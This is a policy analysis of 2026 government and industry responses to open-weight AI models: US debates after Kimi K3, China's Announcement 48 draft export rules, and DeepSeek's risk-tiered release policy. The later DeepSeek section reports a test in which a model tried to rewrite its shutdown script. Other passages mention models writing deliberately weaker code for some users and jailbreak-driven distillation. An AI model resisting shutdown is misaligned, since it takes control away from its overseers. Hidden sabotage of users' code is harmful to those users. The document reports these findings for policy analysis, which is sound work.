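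The campaign against distillation began before Kimi K3. In April, Kratsios' office issued a memorandum about Chinese groups that collected the outputs of American models through proxy accounts and jailbreaks, according to a letter from the U.S. House of Representatives. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told PBS that finding unauthorised distillation among all the legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

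Kratsios also said that Moonshot had illegally acquired Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced. A Bureau of Industry and Security spokesperson said the bureau was formally investigating Chinese firms' use of such chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). The administration has not publicly shown how many Blackwell chips Moonshot has. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, whose company would benefit from action against Chinese competitors, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's.

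### The startups' letter and the industry letter

Opponents organised within days of the first reports. On 22 July the newly formed Little Tech Association sent the administration a letter from 179 startups. The startups argued that losing access to models available abroad would "function as a tax on intelligence". They warned that a ban would kill hundreds of startups and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Next Web. They asked for targeted safeguards instead of broad restrictions (The Standard, *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration*).

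Nobody can check the figure of hundreds of failures, but many developers depend on Chinese models. The Manhattan Institute reports that by April 2026 Chinese labs' models processed more than 45% of the weekly text on OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to many models. OpenRouter's customers are more price-sensitive than most businesses, so the share in the whole economy is probably lower. The two countries were closer on Hugging Face, where Chinese models made up 41% of downloads and American models 36.5% in the year to February 2026.

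A second letter, dated 24 July, came from much larger companies. Microsoft organised it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and Nvidia, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign. Google and OpenAI joined that weekend, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported, but Anthropic did not. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed.

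Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that companies can save money by using small open models for everyday tasks and paying for frontier models only when they need them. It also says customers should be able to change suppliers without losing what they have built. It admits that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but it rejects prohibition because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. It asks the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to demonstrated harms.

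That last request is the weakest part of the letter, because waiting for proof of harm makes sense only when a government can undo its mistake, as it can with a closed model.

Nearly everyone in the dispute had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs open models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out the servers, and startups want low prices. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and cheap Chinese models threatened their revenue. The New York Times reported that both had pushed for restrictions on Chinese competitors, citing national security. OpenAI told the newspaper that open and closed models both had a role. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power. One of Axios' unnamed sources claimed that the leading labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning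 open models every three to five months. No second source has confirmed this, and Anthropic's chief executive denies that his company wants a ban.

### What Amodei proposed

Amodei published his answer on Anthropic's website on 27 July. He distinguishes two dangers, and worries most about an authoritarian government building more powerful models than the United States and using them for military superiority or repression. He argues that open weights are irrelevant to this danger because the most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese lab trains in secret and gives only to the army.

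His second worry is that models could be misused for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or could pursue goals their makers did not intend. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier in these ways, but that banning American businesses from using them would not help.

He also wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, act against smuggling, and crack down on large-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese labs to within a few months of the American frontier. He would require all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to be tested for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release.

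The testing proposal matters most for open weights. Amodei wants tests to establish whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk, but he does not say what should happen to a model that fails. The tests would only inform people if developers could still publish models that failed; otherwise, the policy would prohibit some open models, though not the whole category. Either way, he is accurate in saying he does not want a ban, but open-weight developers have reason to ask which policy he means.

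In *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the London law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that a rich lab can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team can. It accepts that exempting less capable models is the right way to deal with this, but does not want AI labs alone to set the threshold. It also finds it odd that an industry sued for training on allegedly pirated books would complain about distillation.

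The firm's broadest objection is that closed weights only delay states and other capable attackers, who will eventually get what they want. It would prefer to build systems that stay secure when everyone has powerful AI. The firm is probably right about states, but rebuilding the world's software takes years, so its own remedy needs the delay that closed weights provide.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues against banning Chinese models, which Amodei does not propose. It compares such a ban to the American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices at home while Chinese carmakers took over markets abroad. It also says that people who cite national security against Chinese models usually offer little or no evidence.

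Amodei also acknowledges that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to agree. He thinks China might agree to testing for biological weapons risks, because it would also be in danger. A law that applied only in the United States would require testing of OpenAI's next open model but could miss Moonshot's.

### The exemption of 4 August

On 4 August, officials told American AI companies at a closed White House meeting that the testing programme created under the June order would not cover open-weight models. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* attributes this account to unnamed sources. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House does not plan to publish the framework, and that it explicitly does not restrict open models after release.

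The exemption changed very little for Chinese developers. The programme is voluntary, and Moonshot was unlikely to give the NSA an unreleased model. The government can also test a Chinese model without permission after release, or through a hosted service, as it did with Kimi K3. The exemption matters more for American developers of open-weight models, such as OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia, because they might have volunteered. A test before publication is the only kind that could lead them to keep dangerous weights private.

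It was also a setback for Amodei, who had written eight days earlier that he was heartened by the administration's movement towards testing.

The officials' public comments that week were consistent with the exemption. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told a conference in Las Vegas that American open models had a "tremendous role". He said that a formal regulatory regime would strangle the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours. Bessent had proposed an independent regulator, modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers, in which companies would have a significant say. It was unclear whether this would become part of the programme.

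### Why the administration stepped back

The New York Times' sources attribute the retreat to the outcry from Silicon Valley, and the exemption did come 11 days after the industry letter. The administration then concentrated on making American models more competitive. But lobbying may not be the only reason for the retreat. The White House had supported open models since its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and Sacks was telling it that the "Kimi Panic" needed to stop. Chan told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

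A ban on Chinese models would also have been hard to enforce, and costly for American companies, which had few open alternatives as cheap and capable. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* argued that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. In *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, Semafor's technology editor similarly advised hardening defences instead of trying to stop software at the border.

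Officials also had a diplomatic reason to wait. Xi Jinping was due to visit in September, and people in the industry did not expect harsh measures before then. The visit could explain a delay, but it poorly explains why American open-weight models were exempt too.

The joint British and American test that found Kimi K3 well below the frontier in hacking came out during the debate. It may have contributed to officials stepping back from restrictions, but none is known to have cited it as a reason.

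### Congress

Some lawmakers wanted to go further than the White House. On 29 July Cotton (2026), the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked Lutnick to bar all government contractors from using Chinese models. The Defense Department already barred its contractors from using DeepSeek. Cotton was concerned about possible backdoors and American dependence on Chinese technology, and he also wanted the government to support American open models.

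The September draft of a Senate bill comes closest to the expected restrictions. Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating it. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, relays an account based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

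The bill therefore uses danger as its trigger, which none of the July proposals did. But the senators had published no text, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether the bill would cover open-weight models. Reuters named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as American companies with models advanced enough to qualify. If the threshold rises as the most advanced models improve, an open-weight model a few months behind them could fall below it even though it is as capable as closed models that once qualified. The bill had not become law by early December.

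The Open-Source AI Leadership Act is meant to help American open models compete. It would promote them and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). If the bill has a trigger, it is a model's country of origin. Congress was advancing the bill in September, and it is not known to have passed since.

In the House, Democrat Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she wrote with Republican Jay Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would make companies report more safety incidents. It would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new ones, and it would override only weaker state laws. None of the reported changes singles out open weights or lets the government stop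 a release. Obernolte has not agreed to them, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November the Republican chairmen of the House committees on Homeland Security and on China, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, released a report with 12 recommendations. Yeni Şafak says they want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work, and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water. They also want companies to list the models inside their products, so that buyers can tell when an American product contains a Chinese one. None of the recommendations has become law.

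Their staff looked at three American companies during a seven-month investigation. Airbnb used Alibaba's models in customer support, DoorDash had approved several Chinese model families, and Anysphere had built the main model of its coding tool, Cursor, on a Moonshot model. The staff did not establish that any of this had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive information.

Findings from two companies give some support to the worry about hidden flaws. CrowdStrike found in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned a politically sensitive subject such as Tibet. The consultancy Booz Allen reported in June 2026 that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code for users who said they worked for the American government. Neither result proves sabotage. The Manhattan Institute, which cites both, says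 there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor in a model.

These are dangers to the people who use a model, and keeping Chinese models out of government offices is a sensible response. It would not reduce the risk of a criminal using an open-weight model against someone else. Garbarino and Moolenaar also urged the government to speed up development of American open-weight models, so they were not objecting to open weights.

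### New York, Illinois and the November elections

Pillsbury notes that New York and California have gone further than Congress in passing laws on frontier models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same compute threshold as California's SB 53 and similar duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. Neither law exempts open-weight models. Illinois also has a law on frontier models but is not known to have used it against an open-weight release. A federal law could override all three states' laws, depending on which version Congress chooses.

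The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. From January they will choose the committee chairs. Thune and Cruz, two of the three senators behind the September draft, will lose their positions, as will Garbarino and Moolenaar. Democrats have promised to investigate AI companies and Nvidia's chip sales to China. It is less clear who will write the AI bills, because some incoming House chairs are lobbying against a special panel that would reduce their authority.

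The Democratic majorities are too small to pass a law over a president's veto. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to reach a final vote, so Democrats would need four Republicans. To override a veto, they would need two-thirds of each house, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

Democrats do not clearly want to restrict open weights either. The five senators who wrote in August asked for a public, statutory process for deciding when a model is too dangerous, and one of them, Mark Warner, has called for mandatory testing. But the senators' main complaint was that unpredictable restrictions on American models drive customers to Chinese open-weight ones. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has published a plan to let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. A Democratic Congress could take up that plan, but greater disclosure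 and incident reporting look more likely in 2027.

States may move sooner. Democrats flipped six governorships, which gave them 30, and took full control of six more state governments.

### Were officials reacting to danger?

Officials gave several reasons for acting against Chinese models. If an American company had published a model with exactly Kimi K3's abilities, it would have been just as useful to a criminal, but no proposed measure would have affected it. Bessent's stated reason for threatening sanctions was Moonshot's alleged theft through distilling Fable, so his threat would have applied whatever the model's abilities and whether or not Moonshot had published its weights.

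The chip investigation also isn't aimed at open weights, since training a closed Chinese model on smuggled chips would break the same rules. Cotton and the House chairmen object mainly to Chinese origin. Much of the concern is also about market share. Kimi K3 alarmed Washington and investors partly because it was cheap and good, which made them doubt the American lead.

Axios' sources mentioned new cybersecurity fears among the reasons for the renewed push, and officials had earlier considered using the Entity List to address risks from open models. But Kratsios and Bessent talked about theft when they made their case in public.

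The forecast that governments will restrict open-weight models once the models prove dangerous did not clearly fail in July, because Kimi K3 had not shown the kind of danger the forecast requires. The decision of 4 August is stronger evidence against the forecast, because the exemption covered open-weight models in general, including future ones whose abilities nobody yet knew.

Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 on Firefox and CrowdStrike's report on VAPOR PANDA provided better evidence of danger in October. The administration's main new restrictions in November were on chips. It issued a rule on Chinese developers who rent restricted chips through data centres abroad, and it blacklisted seven companies in Southeast Asia. No federal limit on publishing weights was publicly known by early December, though the government had had only five or six weeks to respond.

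The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is still some evidence for the forecast. It shows that the administration will override its preference for light regulation when it is worried enough about a model and has power over the developer. The administration would face its hardest case if an American company were about to publish the weights of a model as capable as Mythos Preview, and no company is known to have tried.

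## China in 2026: draft export licences and developers' own limits

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and the Chinese government has power over these companies that the US and EU lack. In October 2026 it proposed export licences for the country's most advanced AI models, but promised to grant the licences more or less automatically when a company publishes the weights. The strictest known conditions on Chinese open releases came from a developer, DeepSeek, in December.

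### Why Beijing favoured open releases

Chinese labs turned to open weights when they were behind. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how Chinese commentators asked why such breakthroughs were not happening in China, five years after the government launched a national plan for AI. Many Chinese labs built their first models on Meta's Llama, whose weights they could download. DeepSeek's R1, released a little over two years after ChatGPT, showed that they no longer needed to build on an American model.

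Openness also won customers who had little reason to trust an unknown Chinese company. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, it helped Chinese labs gain global users and a recognisable brand, though they gave up revenue. Officials mostly did not interfere. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that Chinese AI regulation mainly covered public online services inside the country, while companies treated open releases on international platforms as research tools and a way to catch up.

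The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that Chinese technology policy follows a cycle. When the Communist Party's leaders feel technologically weak, they use technology to promote growth, and when they feel strong, they reassert control. In its view, DeepSeek's rise had brought the cycle to a turning point. If this is right, Beijing would become stricter as Chinese models improved, whether or not they were dangerous, which would make it harder to tell whether a given restriction was a response to danger.

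### Openness and security in the same documents

The Chinese government was already worried about open models while it was promoting them. In September 2025, two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in the framework about abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. The framework also covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and proposed a way of grading risks that each industry's regulators could adapt. It was not binding, but experts from Alibaba, Huawei and leading research institutes helped write it, and Sheehan and Singer thought it might preview later standards or regulations.

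The commerce ministry's talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai became public in July 2026. Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制* (2026), a legal guide for Chinese exporters, mentions reports that officials were discussing tiered export controls, which would cover model weights and core training data sent abroad. No draft was public at that point.

On 17 July, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Xi Jinping said in a speech that "we must" encourage open source, cooperation and sharing. Webster points out that some observers relied on only part of the speech when they concluded that China would keep publishing its models regardless of the risk. Xi offered four views on the international development of AI. The first was about openness and common benefit, but the second called for greater awareness of risk and for AI to be secure and controllable. Chinese officials also count politically unwelcome content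 among the risks of AI, so a promise of "security" is not necessarily about weapons or hacking.

Version 3.0 of the framework followed in September 2026. Actualno reports that it contained the first official Chinese warning that the most powerful models may bypass their safeguards and resist being shut down. Officials could cite the standards committee's warning to justify a later restriction, but the framework is not known to require anyone to withhold weights.

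### What Announcement 48 contains

On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, a proposal to add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部* (2026) lists 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The ministries accepted comments until 15 November.

The catalogue lists prohibited technologies, which nobody may export, and restricted ones, which a company can export if it gets a licence. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订*, counts six prohibited AI technologies in the draft and 17 restricted ones. The prohibited list includes technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, agents for certain highly sensitive settings, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. The restricted list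 includes AI tools that help find software flaws, models trained on the less sensitive category of "important data", and the core technology of the most advanced large models.

The entry on important data has an exemption that may matter to open-weight developers, who train on very large amounts of text. It applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer meets several other conditions, such as keeping the model from reproducing that data in its answers. If officials measure the share in tokens, a model like DeepSeek's V3, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, could include nearly 15 billion tokens of important data. Data lawfully available to the public does not count against the developer.

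A separate requirement took effect at once. Until the ministries finish revising the catalogue, companies must register with the commerce ministry before they export any of the 40 technologies, even if the export had already begun. Registration applies in four situations:

- a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad
- it licenses technology from China for use abroad
- the technology's owner or controller becomes a foreign entity
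- the ministry tells it to register for some other reason.

To register, a company reports who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at roughly what price. This mainly gives the ministry information and is not a licence application. ChinaTalk says no earlier revision of the catalogue came with a registration requirement, and suggests that Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies against treating the proposed prohibitions as if they were already law.

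The third situation resembles the case of Manus, a Chinese AI startup that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. A takeover has little to do with publishing weights, and its inclusion in the list shows that the ministries had several purposes.

### Which models count as advanced

The draft's entry for large models covers weights, checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for making training or use more efficient. It applies to any model that meets any one of three thresholds: 10²⁶ operations of training compute, two trillion parameters, or a "global leading" level of capability, which the ministries define as ranking in the world's top ten.

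The compute threshold is the one used in the United States in SB 53 and the abandoned export rule. ChinaTalk, which relies on Epoch AI's estimates, says that no released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October, and that the largest training runs took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is a fifth of the Chinese threshold but twice the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk.

Four Chinese models exceed the parameter threshold: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. This test suits Chinese labs better than a test of training computation, because they are short of computing power and often build models that use only a small part of their network for each token. Such models have many parameters but need relatively little computation to train.

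The ranking is the vaguest of the three tests. The ministries would accept public results from "mainstream" testing organisations and large industrial platforms but do not name them, and rankings often disagree. A model could qualify on overall performance, a particular skill, how often people use it, training efficiency or safety. Read literally, the draft could require a licence for a model because it is one of the ten safest in the world, so this test does not measure danger.

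### Kimi K3, a larger successor and a DeepSeek model

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it exceeds the second threshold. But Moonshot has already published the model's weights, and anyone may keep sharing them because the ministries exclude technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. The exclusion would not obviously cover what Moonshot kept private, such as the training code, and the company would probably need a licence to share that with a foreign partner.

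Now suppose that Moonshot builds a successor with 4 trillion parameters, uses 100 billion of them for each token, and trains it on 40 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, training would take

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is less than a quarter of the compute threshold, but the model has twice as many parameters as the second threshold allows. If the draft were finalised unchanged, Moonshot would need a licence before publishing the weights. In the meantime it might have to register. An open licence lets people abroad use Chinese technology, which seems to fit the second of the four situations. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give licensing model weights as an example of that situation. The registration form also has a question about exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk reads as a possible reference to open releases. But companies have to judge for themselves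 whether the requirement applies to them.

It is less clear whether a new DeepSeek model would need a licence. In October, none of the company's models had more than two trillion parameters, although ChinaTalk expected its next release to. V3 took about a thirtieth of the compute in the first threshold. A new model of about the same size would therefore need a licence only if it ranked in the top ten by use, which it might, given how popular DeepSeek's models are.

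This appears to leave a gap, because public testers cannot rank a model before its release. If DeepSeek published the weights of a moderately sized model the day it launched the model, they would be public, and so outside the rule, before testers could rank it. The gap is smaller when a company offers a hosted service first, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, because testers have time to rank the model before the weights come out.

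### Publishing weights counts as export

The etnet and ChinaTalk reports on open releases are compatible, though they seem to conflict. etnet mentions that the rule doesn't cover technology that is already public, which a reader could take to mean that open models are exempt. ChinaTalk stresses that exporting weights would require a licence. The commerce ministry reconciled the two points in answers to journalists, which the Chinese news site IT之家 reprinted.

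The ministry treats open-sourcing listed AI technology as a technology export. It says such exports will qualify for automatic licences and other simplified procedures, so a company can in most cases export as soon as it has filed. The exclusion for public technology covers only technology that is already public. A new model above a threshold would therefore need a licence for its first publication, and the developer could expect to get one quickly. Others could then pass the weights on freely.

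The treatment depends a great deal on how the company makes a model available.

| What a Chinese company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through a website, app or programming interface | Not a technology export |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Export, with an automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Export, and may qualify for an automatic licence |
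| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Export, with an ordinary licence |
| Shares weights that are already public | Outside the rule |

China's draft export rules would scrutinise a company more closely for giving a model to one foreign customer than for releasing it to everybody, as the Biden administration's export rule did. This makes little sense as a way to keep dangerous models from criminals, since the single customer can be identified. It makes more sense as a way to control private deals over valuable technology without discouraging open releases.

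The draft is also milder than the July reports of limits on overseas access suggested. It would let foreigners keep using even the most advanced models through hosted services.

Even with automatic licences, the ministry would learn of each large release when the developer filed. Officials who later wanted to examine certain models could replace the automatic licence with an ordinary one without building a new system. According to Mondaq, Article 20 of China's Foreign Trade Law already allows the commerce ministry to temporarily prohibit or restrict the export of a technology that is not in the catalogue, if the State Council approves. Beijing therefore has the legal authority to stop an open release with or without Announcement 48.

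The simplified procedures are only a proposal. On 17 November, two days after comments closed, Jincheng Tongda & Neal described the catalogue as a draft and told companies not to rely on the promised exemptions until the ministries publish the final version. No final version was publicly known by early December. ChinaTalk notes that the wait unintentionally gives a company with a very large model nearly ready a reason to publish it before the rule becomes final.

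### Would the hacking provisions stop a dangerous model?

The ministry's first stated reason for the AI entries was safety. It warned that non-state actors might use AI systems that generate malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, the defence industry or government systems, and it said it wanted to keep AI under human control. This reason is close to what people had in mind when they predicted that governments would restrict dangerous models. It also concerns what the technology can do, unlike the measures American officials discussed in July.

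But it is unclear whether the hacking entries would apply to an ordinary open-weight model. Jincheng Tongda & Neal read the prohibitions as depending partly on the technology's intended use and on whether its targets are sensitive, such as critical infrastructure. GLM-5.3 can write working attacks on Firefox, but Z.ai built it as a general-purpose model. In its answers, the ministry did not explain how it would classify a model that is good at hacking but was not built for it.

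If officials treated the model as prohibited malicious-code technology, its developer could not publish the weights. If they treated it as restricted flaw-finding technology, it would apparently qualify for the same automatic licence as any other open release. Defenders would welcome that, because they need to find flaws too, but the licence would not keep the model from attackers. The ministry says the great majority of AI technology will remain free to export, so it probably intends to use the prohibition sparingly.

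### What Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot and Z.ai did

Some companies changed what they released without waiting for the rule. Alibaba withheld the weights of a flagship model but still publishes smaller ones, such as Qwen4-35B-A3B, which by its name has 35 billion parameters. TechNode reported that release on the same day it published *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' offensive hacking abilities, and Actualno reports that Alibaba did too. Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks so that security companies could examine the model.

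A delay gives defenders a temporary head start. Reducing a model's hacking ability changes its weights, so unlike a filter, the reduction carries over to every copy and lasts until someone restores the ability with further training. It may also make the model less useful to people who defend networks, since they look for the same flaws as attackers.

Outsiders have had little evidence for judging any of this. Actualno cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies. Only about 31 of the models (3.6%) had published safety test results.

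DeepSeek's own record on safety testing was thin. In December 2024 it joined sixteen other Chinese companies in promising to test their models for severe threats and to be open about their limitations (Singer, 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*). Nine months later, SCMP's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* (2025) reported, citing one unnamed person, that the company did run such tests internally. But the documentation for V3.2, released in December 2025, did not mention any. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* said that if DeepSeek had really skipped the tests, this was extremely irresponsible, though V3.2 itself was probably not capable enough to be dangerous.

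### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December

In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that open source was an unshakeable principle and that the company would open even its strongest models. АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой* (2026) takes the remark from Russian retellings, so the wording is uncertain. On 3 December the company published the 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*, which makes that promise conditional.

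DeepSeek still describes open weights as its path. In its view, the question is usually through which channel and under what conditions to release a model, and rarely whether to release it. It will now approve a model separately for its hosted service and for download. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that a model could therefore be available on DeepSeek's website while its weights stay private, and that the company has not yet closed any particular model.

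DeepSeek assesses four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control. For each, it compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones, and assigns a level. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* gives the conditions.

| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
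|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce risk, tests without guardrails, approval, and consideration of a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | No publication unless a red-line analysis finds a sufficient safety margin and the company documents it |

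A red line is a level of danger DeepSeek is unwilling to reach, and the safety margin is the gap between that line and the risk that remains after DeepSeek has taken precautions. Rating the four areas separately is sensible because a model can be mediocre on general benchmarks and still be unusually good at chemistry or hacking, which an average would hide.

DeepSeek requires tests without guardrails because the filters on its hosted service do not come with the weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will turn those filters off and test the model again in all four areas. This test is weaker than OpenAI's test of gpt-oss because it leaves the model's refusal training intact, whereas OpenAI deliberately trained gpt-oss for harm as part of its test.

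If DeepSeek finds no adequate margin at L3, it may postpone releasing the weights, publish a different version or limit some of the model's abilities, according to the business site Inc. Russia.

### Who judges the margin

DeepSeek's AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee, which has at least seven members, must approve the publication of any L2 or L3 model. The company also promises to keep its safety testing teams independent of the teams that manage releases. This is better than letting the product team decide, but the committee is part of the company whose models it reviews.

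The committee has no numerical threshold against which others could check its decisions. DeepSeek says its red lines depend mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still at an early stage. For biology this is at least honest, since nobody has agreed how to measure how much a model helps a would-be attacker. Two careful committees could therefore look at the same results and disagree about whether the margin is sufficient.

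DeepSeek will add a statement to the documentation of future models about the risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish. ChinaTechNews points out that the company has not promised to publish the full analysis of the safety margin. Outsiders will be able to see that the committee approved a model but may not be able to check the reasoning. DeepSeek has no known legal duty in China to follow the policy and can rewrite it.

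### Levels that move with the competition

DeepSeek defines all three levels by comparison with its rivals, so a model's level can fall even though the model is unchanged and just as useful to a criminal. On an invented scale of hacking ability, suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 50 and the leading closed ones score 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 82 is at L3, and the company withholds it because it cannot show a margin. If the leading closed models score 110 half a year later, the same model falls to L2. If another lab then publishes a model that scores 90, DeepSeek's falls to L1, and the company can publish it under standard procedures.

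This could happen within months, given how closely open-weight models have followed closed ones in hacking.

The argument for such a rule is that a model that scores 82 poses little marginal risk when criminals can already download one that scores 90. DeepSeek also guards against the gradual increase in danger that OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with earlier open models could miss. Any model that matches or beats the strongest open one is at L2 or above, so it must undergo a red-line analysis, however small its advance. The red lines are meant to be limits on danger that don't depend on what competitors do.

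The policy's weak point is that if a rival without a similar policy publishes a dangerous model, no L1 rule would keep DeepSeek from doing the same. The policy would be much stricter, with no change to its text, if all the leading open-weight developers adopted it. The first developer to approach a red line would then have to stop, which would also keep the L1 boundary from moving for the others.

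Comparisons with closed models could also make DeepSeek's model look closer to the frontier than it is. ChinaTechNews says DeepSeek will use leading closed models available through an API. The American companies have restricted access to some of their best hacking models, and their public models refuse many dangerous requests. If DeepSeek compares its unguarded model with these public ones, its own will reach L3 sooner than it should, which would err on the side of caution, possibly unintentionally.

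### Why the companies and the government acted

DeepSeek gives safety as its reason for the policy, and parts of the policy are hard to explain otherwise. A company that only wanted an excuse to close its best models would not need to rate four risk areas separately or retest without filters. About a week before the policy appeared, according to ChinaTechNews, the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them. The difference shows why a company should test the model as people will download it, without the filters. The finding is very unlikely to have caused the policy, because a week is little time to write a 12-page framework and get a company to accept it. CrowdStrike's October report on hackers who used a DeepSeek model is a more plausible influence, but DeepSeek is not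 known to have cited it.

State pressure may have shaped DeepSeek's policy, but this is unproven. The talks with other companies became public in July, the month of Liang's remark, and Framework 3.0 and Announcement 48 followed before the policy in December. DeepSeek's executives could have seen where the government was heading without being given an order. But DeepSeek's policy is stricter about open weights than the government's own draft, which would license their publication automatically. Officials may have been content to let the companies make the hard decisions, or the companies may have moved first. Unless documents or participants reveal more, DeepSeek's limit has to count as a company's decision, which only weakly supports the forecast that governments will step in.

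Protecting valuable technology explains Announcement 48 better than danger does. The ministries put large models in the same list as methods for making solar cells, and one of their tests for a large model is its popularity. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？*, a Hong Kong commentary, reads the list as a declaration that these technologies are national assets, and as leverage against American controls on chips. ChinaTalk finds two motives, intellectual property and state security, and notes that Xi has long treated intellectual property as part of state security. The promise to allow publication of models weakens this explanation, because a government worried about losing its best models would hardly make it. But published weights do not give away the training data or code, and the draft would require a licence to export the code privately.

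Companies also have a commercial reason to withhold models. DeepSeek publishes its models under the MIT licence, which lets any hosting provider sell access to them without paying DeepSeek. If the company keeps its strongest model private, customers who want it must use DeepSeek's own service. Inc. Russia expects this to make business customers more dependent on that service, although those who must keep data on their own machines could turn to open models from Alibaba or Moonshot. The policy suits this commercial interest because the models at L3 are often the ones people would pay most for, while those at L1 are weaker than a model customers can already get for free. The commercial motive is clearer at Alibaba, which began to withhold models for this reason before the talks with the ministry.

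European law may have shaped the wording of DeepSeek's policy. The title uses the AI Act's term "systemic risk", and the four risk areas nearly match the four in the EU's Code of Practice. The main difference is that the Code also includes radiological and nuclear weapons. A written policy would be useful to a company that expected questions from the European Commission, which has reportedly sent some to Chinese developers. But DeepSeek has not signed the Code, and it also had a Chinese source. ChinaTechNews reports that the policy refers to red lines in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory that is separate from the government's Framework 3.0.

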